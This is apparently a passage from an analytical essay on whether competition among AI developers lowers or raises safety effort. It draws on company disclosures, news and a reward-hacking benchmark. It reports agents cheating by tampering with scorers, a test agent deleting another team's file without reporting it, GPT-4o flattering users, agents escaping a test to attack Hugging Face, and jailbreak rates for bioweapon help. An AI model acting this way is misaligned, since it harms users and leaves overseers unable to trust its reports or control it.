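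The game also differs from the AI industry in ways that could make real developers either more or less careful than the players. A setback in the game hurts only the player who has it, whereas an AI accident can hurt others too, so developers have less reason to be careful. But safe development can also win a company customers, recruits and regulators' trust, which are reasons for more care that the game leaves out. Players also knew the exact risk and saw every choice their rival made, while developers see one another's products and public claims but usually not the tests a rival skipped. Developers may cut fewer corners because they can't see rivals doing it, or more because they assume rivals are.

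The participants played for a bonus of at most £5, and a company's decisions pass through boards, lawyers and safety teams. The percentages from the game are therefore not estimates of how often a developer would cut safety.

### Broken pledges and shorter tests

Company records could provide more direct evidence, but most of the available figures, such as Anthropic's 6 percent of research computing power and Olson's staffing estimate, describe only one point in time. They cannot show whether safety effort has fallen or whether competition caused any decline.

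A company can do more safety work even as the share of its computing power used for safety falls. Suppose it increased its total computing power from 100 to 400 units, and the part used for safety from 10 to 24. The safety share would fall from 10 to 6 percent, but the amount used for safety would more than double. Whether that increase is enough depends on how quickly the dangers grow.

OpenAI made the best-known pledge on safety spending. In July 2023, it set up a team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had lost out to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported,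 citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing 20 percent.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it would acquire later. If that computing power had tripled every year, by mid-2025 the company could have met the pledge with only about 2 percent of its total.

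Testing times also fell at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that staff and outside testers had recently had only days to evaluate the company's newest models, down from several months previously and from six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. The newspaper attributed the change to pressure to stay competitive, and one tester thought growing demand had made OpenAI want to release sooner. The company said automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Shorter testing would probably make a model less safe if it resulted from pressure to release early, but not necessarily if it resulted from more efficient tests.

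### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe safety as a business matter when it prepared to sell shares to the public. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in the registration statement it filed in October 2026 cover risks to the business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

The most concrete evidence in Anthropic's disclosures is that the company postponed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth. The delay shows that a developer can put off training to improve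 security even while racing close rivals. But the delay also protected Anthropic's own interests, because stolen weights would give a competitor or a foreign government the company's most valuable product.

Anthropic presents weak safety as a business risk too. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026), the company warned that a harmful event could bring lawsuits, regulatory action and a loss of customers, and that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. That is a reason to doubt that liability and insurance will make developers careful, at least about the largest disasters. Anthropic acknowledged that commercial goals and competitive pressure also affect its safety decisions.

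A safety decision can harm a company well beyond the loss of the contract it gives up. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its public position on safety could bring closer scrutiny and disproportionate regulation. The company was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk after their dispute about military use. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere.

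These warnings are weak evidence about Anthropic's behaviour. Companies have a legal incentive to list anything that might hurt investors, so a warning that safety could reduce revenue does not show how often it has. Anthropic also had a reason to reassure people about to buy its shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. By his reading, the company will not slow development unless the whole industry does, and expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to speed up its own improvement.

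Anthropic says its assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether it would still do so after missing a revenue target. Under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. Sharma suggests that a board should calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before it approves a launch, to find out whether the delay would cause a financial crisis. Anthropic could probably survive such a delay, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, but it is less certain that its managers would accept a bad quarter.

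### Rivalry, commercial pressure or cheaper methods

Rivalry reduces safety effort if a developer would have done more without competitors close behind. Anthropic has come close to saying this about itself. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, it removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Kaplan's statement is direct testimony about motive, though a company that wants to relax a commitment for any reason may find it easier to blame its rivals.

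AI developers would face ordinary commercial pressure even without rivals. In an example by Sharma, a company has promised customers delivery and reserved computing capacity, and its finance chief expects a shortfall in the quarter's results. Nobody in the example mentions a competitor. Commercial pressure explains Leike's complaint about products at least as well as rivalry does. Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion on infrastructure, as EconoTimes notes, and a monopolist with the same commitments would also want to release its models early. The two pressures are hard to separate completely, because developers presumably make such commitments partly to keep up with each other.

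More efficient methods could reduce the staff, time or money a developer devotes to safety without making its models less safe. OpenAI gave this reason for its shorter tests. Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". A smaller share of staff in safety roles might therefore do as much work as before. But Anthropic also warned that misaligned models could undermine that research, and that its ability to measure how aligned its models are may decline. If so, part of the apparent gain in efficiency is an unnoticed loss of quality in the safety work.

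Dated records of safety testing would help separate the effects of rivalry from those of ordinary commercial pressure. For each model, a developer would have to disclose its planned and actual testing time and the reason for any difference. If rivalry is the main cause, tests should shorten after a competitor announces a release, especially when the two developers are closely matched. If commercial pressure is the main cause, tests should shorten near the end of a quarter or a delivery date, even for products with no close competitor.

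Outside researchers could check whether testing has simply become more efficient by running the longer tests on a sample of released models and counting the serious problems that the shorter tests missed. If they found few, the gain in efficiency would be real. There is some reason to expect more, since one person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months of testing.

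Anthropic's own rules could provide the most direct evidence of rivalry. The company sometimes justifies going ahead by arguing that its systems add relatively little to the danger other developers' systems already create. Sharma notes that if a decision relies heavily on this argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the board, must both explicitly approve the risk report. If Anthropic published the number of these approvals and the safeguards it would otherwise have required, readers could see how often its competitors' conduct had lowered its standard.

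## How safety work wins talent, customers and influence

Competition can also raise safety effort if careful developers gain something their rivals want. The hope that this will happen across the industry is called the "race to the top", and its best-known advocate is Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom. He says Anthropic set out to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety.

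### How the race to the top should work

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a developer can influence others by publishing its safety methods for them to adopt and by showing, through its commercial success, that careful practice is affordable. In this account, good practice also attracts staff and customers, so rivals copy it to avoid losing theirs. Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

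Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of a particular practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, and he compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it happens without central direction.

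Amodei admits that a developer leading the field does more to raise its rivals' safety standards but also makes the whole field move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race on capabilities as well as one on safety, which is a bad deal if even the best safety practice is still woefully inadequate. Amodei says a company in second place can still run a race to the top, though with less influence, and Mowshowitz treats this as an argument against racing for the lead. Amodei also argues for staying ahead because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

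The strategy's two aims, gaining an advantage and spreading good practice, also work against each other. A practice that attracts recruits because only one company has it stops attracting them once everyone has copied it. A company that cared only about profit would keep its best safety methods secret, or prefer methods that rivals could not easily copy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists these spillovers, where rivals benefit from a company's research, among the reasons developers invest too little in safety research. Publishing makes sense for a company that wants its rivals to be safer, either because it values safety itself or because a rival's accident would hurt it too.

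### Staff

Some senior researchers have changed employer over safety. Jan Leike joined Anthropic in the same month he left OpenAI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment. He left Anthropic about six months later. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks job changes, reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to move to OpenAI. Anthropic was also growing quickly and its shares were gaining value, so safety probably explains only part of that ratio.

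Recruits' stated reasons for joining a company are weaker evidence than what they give up to join. Mowshowitz worries that candidates mention a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the companies they turned down a false idea of how much the practice matters. A candidate who rejected a much larger offer would be more convincing. Such offers exist. Karpf (2026) says in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic's competitors have offered top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay.

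A company that attracts people who worry about AI can also lose them because of that worry. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin lists warnings from the companies' own researchers among the reasons the debate became so urgent that month.

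### Customers

Customers can make a developer fix a problem quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But customers had also helped to cause the problem, since they reward what they like and may like something that is bad for them. Users who tried the new version before its general release had tended to like it, and OpenAI went ahead even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off.

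Businesses have more reason to pay for reliability as they let AI agents work unsupervised. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Few companies would want to give such an agent access to their files, whatever they think about the larger risks of AI.

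### Investors and governments

Investors may value safety as protection against lawsuits and scandals, but they also want growth. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on a Saturday in September. Martin notes that AI stocks fell the following week, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety concerns would delay the company's stock-market listing. Anthropic went ahead with its listing and still found plenty of buyers. Its investors may have trusted it to manage the risks, or doubted that it would slow down.

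Whether safety work earns a government's trust depends a lot on what that government wants. Anthropic's limits on military use turned the Pentagon against it. But the White House Accord later advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company.

### A say in the rules

A developer that adopts a practice early can show legislators that the practice is workable, and will have little to change if it becomes law. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic supported the bill and had published such a framework two years earlier.

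Suppose embedded evaluators cost a developer $50 million a year (an invented figure) and only Anthropic has them. A law requiring every developer to have them would not raise Anthropic's costs, but it would only remove Anthropic's cost disadvantage. Anthropic would gain an advantage only if the rule were harder for others to meet. That is likely for smaller companies, because $50 million is less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 5 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion.

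### Which practices have spread

Safety frameworks have spread more visibly than any other practice. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025.

Government deadlines explain these dates at least as well as competition does. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before an international AI summit in Seoul. There, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta published its own a week before that summit. Anthropic's example may still have mattered, because it gave governments something concrete to ask for. If so, the practice spread to Anthropic's slower rivals mainly through political pressure, and less through pressure from recruits and customers.

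Safeguards against biological weapons spread faster. Anthropic introduced stronger ones with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with its ChatGPT agent two months later. But both companies had already promised to add safeguards when their models became capable enough, and their models approached that point at about the same time. OpenAI might well have acted in July even without Anthropic's example.

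The events of September 2026 raise the same problem. According to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, OpenAI quickly agreed to Anthropic's proposal for embedded evaluators. But weeks earlier, the public had learned that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so OpenAI had its own reasons to accept outside scrutiny. The companies' endorsement of a slower pace within nine hours is also less impressive than it looks, because endorsing a slower pace is far easier than adopting one.

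Developers can also lower their safety standards to match their competitors'. OpenAI's framework, adopted in April 2025, allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its commitment to pause.

The evidence for the race to the top would be stronger if a developer lost recruits or customers because it lacked a safety practice, then adopted the practice with no government deadline approaching. Amodei describes this happening with recruits, but he calls the practice "X" and doesn't name the companies that adopted it, so nobody else can check his account.

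### How often AI agents cheat

A public comparison from December 2026 suggests that different developers' models fail at different rates. We would expect roughly similar rates if developers had matched one another's safety practices closely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results from 17 safety benchmarks. One covers reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, whether by tampering with the program that scores it, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary it should respect. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. The table shows some of the results.

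| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

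The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the four models whose weights anyone can download had rates of 16.6 to 44.1 percent.

Differences between developers explain only part of this. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, although they all share a safety framework. Flash is Google's line of faster and cheaper models, whose buyers may care more about price. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5, so a developer can make a lot of progress between versions. The weaker models may be further behind in a race to the top that is working, and results from a single month can't rule this out.

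The exact order is also somewhat uncertain. Faisal reports that the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so it is hard to say how far the model trails OpenAI's best or leads Google's. The ranking also changes with the type of failure. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A low cheating rate may partly reflect skill, because a more capable agent can complete more tasks without cheating. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself under a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to developers.

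Other measurements of cheating are hard to compare with Gray Swan's. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

The tracker could strengthen the race to the top. It lets businesses choose the agent that cheats least, which was hard when most safety data came from the developers. If customers care about cheating and competition works as Amodei describes, the lowest-ranked models should improve noticeably over the next few releases, most of all where businesses are the main buyers.

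### Why markets neglect rare catastrophes

Market pressure depends on customers noticing a failure, and they mostly notice common ones. To be 95 percent confident that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in $N$ tasks, a customer needs to observe about $3N$ tasks without seeing the failure. A business that runs 1,000 tasks a day can check for a 1 in 100 failure in less than a day. It would need about 82 years to check for a 1 in 10 million failure, even though a model that performs billions of tasks would produce hundreds of them.

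Complaints from users show the same pattern. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. About 79 percent describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4 percent describe severe harm. The largest category is overeagerness, with 1,566 reports, while only 15 concern hidden backdoors. These counts reflect what developers hear about from their customers, not how often agents hide backdoors, because users cannot report a backdoor they have not noticed.

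*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* separates accidents that harm a company's customers from accidents that harm people who never bought its product. Customers can take their business elsewhere, which adds to the pressure from lawsuits. Because outsiders have no business to withdraw, their protection depends more on liability, which is weakest for disasters that cost more than a company can pay.

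Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 2.9 percent chance of breaking through the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2 percent chance on Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have even odds of at least one success in 24 attempts on Astra or 11 on Neon, though the answer might not be enough to make a weapon. An ordinary business customer would not notice this difference, and might even prefer weaker safeguards if the model refused fewer harmless requests.

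Reputation fills part of this gap, but developers share a reputation with their rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares a serious AI accident to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged the whole nuclear industry's reputation. A developer that prevents such an accident also protects its rivals, who give it nothing in return, so it has too little reason to pay for prevention. But a careful developer that would suffer for a rival's accident has a selfish reason to want stricter rules for everyone, which could also make the public safer.

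### Being safe and seeming safe

A developer can gain from safety in ways that differ greatly in their value to the public. Its product may be safer, in which case it should keep the gain after an independent test. It may only have a reputation for safety, in which case it would lose the gain if customers and recruits knew the facts. Or it may benefit from a safety rule that costs its rivals more, even if the rule makes nobody safer.

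A developer's reputation for safety does not always match its test results. Anthropic is the developer best known for safety, but OpenAI's models had the four lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests. A recruit or customer who relied on reputation alone would probably have guessed wrong about which developer's models cheated least. Cheating is only one kind of failure, though, and Anthropic may well do better on others.

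Safetywashing means presenting something as progress on safety when it does little to make AI safer. A developer can do this without being dishonest, because scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, as Ren and colleagues showed in 2024. The developer can then report better safety when it has mostly built a more capable model. A more deliberate case would be a safety framework without the staff to carry it out, which is roughly what reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* suspected at xAI.

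Karpf makes a related charge about Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to have these supervisors. He argues that evaluators who earned a fraction of what Anthropic's employees earn would eventually apply for jobs there, while evaluators who earned as much would depend on money from people invested in the company. He expects the arrangement to be closer to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can take away any authority held by METR, the nonprofit Amodei named as a possible evaluator.

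Amodei has partly answered Karpf's objection, because he wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory and offered Anthropic's voluntary commitment as a first step. The two agree more than their tone suggests. But until such a law exists, the objection still holds, and the evaluators' independence will depend on who pays them and whether they can publish criticism without permission.

### Regulatory capture and the dispute over motives

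Regulatory capture occurs when a dominant company shapes the rules of its industry for its own benefit. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of seeking it and argues that more regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. Karpf, who otherwise wants much tougher regulation, also thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, because the government would require other companies to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

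David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chair of the president's council on science and technology, made the most prominent attack on the September calls to slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told Anthropic and OpenAI they were free to slow down at once. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to replace product liability with an approval process. In *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he told CBS News that the fear of AI was becoming a panic. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

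The suggestion that Anthropic arranged Coxon's message is hard to believe. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Anthropic would have had little reason to want that said a month before it sold shares to the public.

The more serious argument is that leading companies could gain commercially from a slowdown. EconoTimes lists several ways this could happen. A slowdown might delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller and Chinese competitors. The leaders could also spend less on new models and earn more from existing ones, and they would have an excuse if progress levelled off. This last explanation now looks weaker, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models in the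 following two months.

Amodei answered the general charge in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. SB 53, for example, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic wants the government to test the most advanced models more strictly. The pacing he prefers would limit only the best models, so companies that were behind could catch up. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies.

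This is a good answer for start-ups, although their SB 53 exemption is not quite complete. A company that trains a model with enough computing power has to report serious incidents whatever its revenue, but few small companies could afford to train one. The answer is weaker for close rivals, because a competitor just behind Anthropic might be large enough to face every requirement without having Anthropic's experience of meeting them. Chinese developers would face the export controls that Amodei also supports, so they would not be free to catch up in the same way.

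Amodei told Baker that pacing would hurt the business interests of the leading companies, but in his September essay he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both statements can be true if the leaders keep their positions relative to one another while the companies behind them gain ground. Anthropic's losses would then depend on how quickly those companies caught up, and might be very small if the pace still let the leaders improve.

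Amodei's published position fits poorly with Sacks's claim that the companies want to replace liability. In his November essay, Amodei says that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. But Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have limited that freedom, so critics have some reason to judge the company by the bills it writes.

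If investors had expected the calls for a slowdown to produce a profitable cartel, shares in AI companies should have risen, but they fell. This is weak evidence against the cartel theory because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares yet, and a slowdown would hurt chipmakers even if it enriched the companies that buy their chips.

Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes the Guardian's report that the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips used to train models, argued for developing AI as fast as possible. Other executives seem to want rules mainly for predictability. Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026) describes some who backed President Trump's deregulation and later complained that his improvised restrictions were worse than anything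 his predecessor had proposed.

A rule that benefits a company may still be a good one, and the company may support it sincerely. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but argues that he still puts his commercial ambitions first, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, sometimes does not, and sometimes has less choice than outsiders can see.

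A company's motive for supporting a rule matters most for predicting what it will do when the rule starts to hurt its business. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. The best evidence against his prediction would be Anthropic continuing to support a limit on the most advanced models while a rival used the time to overtake it.

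## The argument that careful developers should be in the lead

In the race to the top, a careful developer makes AI safer by getting its rivals to copy it. Another argument for careful developers to compete is that a lead gives them time to work on safety, whether or not their rivals copy them. A developer whose best model is six months ahead of its nearest rival's can stop improving it for almost six months, spend that time on safety, and still be first. A developer that is level with its rivals would fall behind if it paused.

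The argument needs five premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming regardless of what any one developer does.
2. It matters who builds it first.
3. A careful developer can get a lead and keep it.
4. The developer will spend that lead on safety.
5. The lead will be long enough for the safety work to succeed.

Anthropic has published a version of the first two. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet" and argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. This falls short of the full argument, because a company can be at the frontier without being ahead, and Amodei denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI first. But *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning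 that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just left the company, as saying that its staff were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected no rival to be as responsible.

### A six-month lead and a nine-month programme

Suppose developer A has built a model that it considers too dangerous to release or improve until it has done nine months of safety work. Its rival B is six months behind. If A stops improving its models and B continues at its usual pace, B has an equally capable model after six months, when A has finished two-thirds of the work. If B reacts by working 50 percent faster, it catches up after four months, when A has done less than half of the work.

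In general, a lead of $L$ months gives A $L/v$ months for safety work, where $v$ is B's speed relative to its usual pace. The nine-month programme therefore requires a lead of nine months if B does not react, and 13.5 months if B speeds up by half.

A can make better use of its lead by starting the safety work early. If it could do four of the nine months' work on weaker models, the remaining five would fit into a six-month lead unless B sped up by more than 20 percent. A could also keep improving its models at half speed, which would make the lead last 12 months if B did not react. But safety work done on the earlier models might not apply to the newer ones.

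Even if A finishes in time, B's model will be as dangerous as A's was at the start. A then has to persuade B to adopt its safety methods, or use its own AI to protect people from B's. Amodei partly relies on the second option, since he expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. The time needed to build those defences also has to come out of A's lead.

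### Whether powerful AI is coming regardless

The first premise is plausible for one company considered alone. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would keep building and probably hire many of its staff. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the gains from more computing power continued for only another year or two, which would leave little time to stop it.

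The premise that powerful AI is coming regardless is much weaker for the companies as a group. It is coming largely because they are all building it, and each can point to the others as the reason it can't stop. Karpf argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Amodei partly agrees. He calls a pause infeasible, but his proposals for pacing AI assume that governments and companies can choose how fast it advances.

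A developer that joins the race may also change when powerful AI arrives. Suppose its entry brings the date forward by a year but gives it a six-month lead. Its entry makes things worse unless it makes at least as much safety progress in those six months as safety researchers everywhere would have made in the lost year. A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* had a similar worry and thought the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic was speeding up the whole field.

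### What being first is worth

How much it matters who is first depends on how much safer the careful developer is. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless developer's AI would have a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful developer's a 20 percent chance. If the careful developer enters the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 30 to 25 percent. That benefit disappears if the extra competition makes both developers hurry, and this raises the risk from each one's AI by five percentage points.

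The difference between careful developers and their rivals may be small for the most advanced systems. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. A careful developer without such a plan may still notice danger sooner, but it cannot apply a solution that its rivals lack.

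Being first also matters less if the winner gains little power over the others. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write mainly about states, but much of their reasoning applies to companies. People who favour racing usually assume that the winner gets a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead would be enough. The winner might need to be at the thirtieth level of capability while its rivals were still at the fifteenth. If so, a careful developer with a lead of a few months could not stop careless rivals from finishing their own systems, but it would also have less to fear from coming second.

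### Getting a lead and keeping it

Catching up is often easier than leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite diminishing returns to computing power and data, which make each advance at the frontier more expensive. Followers can also train their models on the leader's outputs or steal its weights. In 2025, they placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five protects against a determined and well-equipped state.

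A developer may not know how long its lead is. Karpf wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic was winning the race, but his evidence was mostly commercial, such as the company's recent profits. Nolan reports that in late August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. A company that seems three months ahead based on released models could be level or behind if we count unreleased ones.

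AI that speeds up its own development could give the leader a much larger advantage in capability without necessarily giving it more time. A rival that begins the same process six months later may still reach each level of capability six months later, so the leader can pause for no longer than before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that such fast progress makes it more likely that nobody stays in control of the systems, which would make the lead worthless.

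### Spending the lead on safety

A developer that pauses to work on safety uses up its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that catastrophic risks can appear at many stages, including long after the first AGI, so one pause may not be enough. In the example, B catches up during A's first pause, so A has no lead left when it builds the next dangerous model. A therefore has a good reason to save its lead for later, and the same reason will apply each time it considers pausing. A sincere developer could keep reasoning this way and never slow down before the race ends.

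Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple account of what safe development requires, from Joe Carlsmith, who co-wrote the constitution. In this account, development is safe as long as a developer's most capable model stays within the range of capability that the developer knows how to handle. Tests can show that a model is about to leave that range, but they are of little use unless the developer can then hold back. A developer that races therefore gets less benefit from the safety research it pays for.

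Anthropic's record on holding back is mixed. The forum commenter recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front, to keep its research relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff a similar impression, but later released models, such as Claude 3 Opus, that did not fit it. Anthropic came closest to promising to give up its lead when it made a commitment to pause, which it has since abandoned. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) describes that commitment as a pledge to halt development if the company failed to control the risks. Anthropic did delay a training run to improve security, which shows that it will give up weeks, but the argument depends on it giving up most of its lead while rivals catch up.

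### Whether the time would be enough

Amodei's estimate of the time needed is longer than any lead a developer is likely to have. In September, he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment. He hopes to get that time from coordinated pacing and does not suggest that Anthropic's lead could provide it.

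*Against racing to AGI* argues that the effort to get a lead can use up the time the lead was supposed to provide. For developers that want to win in order to be safe, this is the paper's most important argument. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a better one replaces it, so they know less when dangerous models arrive. If those models are two years away at the normal pace, racing leaves the researchers one year.

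The best reply is that alignment research depends on advanced models, both as objects of study and as research assistants. Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, a careful developer should hurry to the dangerous level of capability and then stop. This strategy works only if its rival does not speed up much in response. If developer A covers two years of progress in one while developer B keeps to the normal pace, A can spend its one-year lead studying its most capable model, and it still has two years in total before B catches up. But if B also doubles its speed, A gains no lead and loses one of those two years.

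The claim that researchers lose half their time also assumes that safety research doesn't get faster. If AI doubled the speed of safety research too, researchers could do as much with each generation of models as before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to direct most AI labour to capabilities rather than safety. Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research computing power is consistent with this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that many dangers require new laws, political agreements and changes in institutions, which take time however good the models are.

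### When racing is in a developer's interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put their conclusions into a decision matrix for two actors that each choose whether to race. The table shows one actor's payoffs, first as advocates of racing see them and then after each of two corrections. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Who races | Advocates' view | After adding the dangers of a race | After also doubting that the winner would dominate |
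|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this actor | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The advocates' view describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which the actor does better by racing no matter what its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. After both corrections, the actor gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races (a payoff of 1 rather than 0). These payoffs alone therefore give it no reason to hold back.

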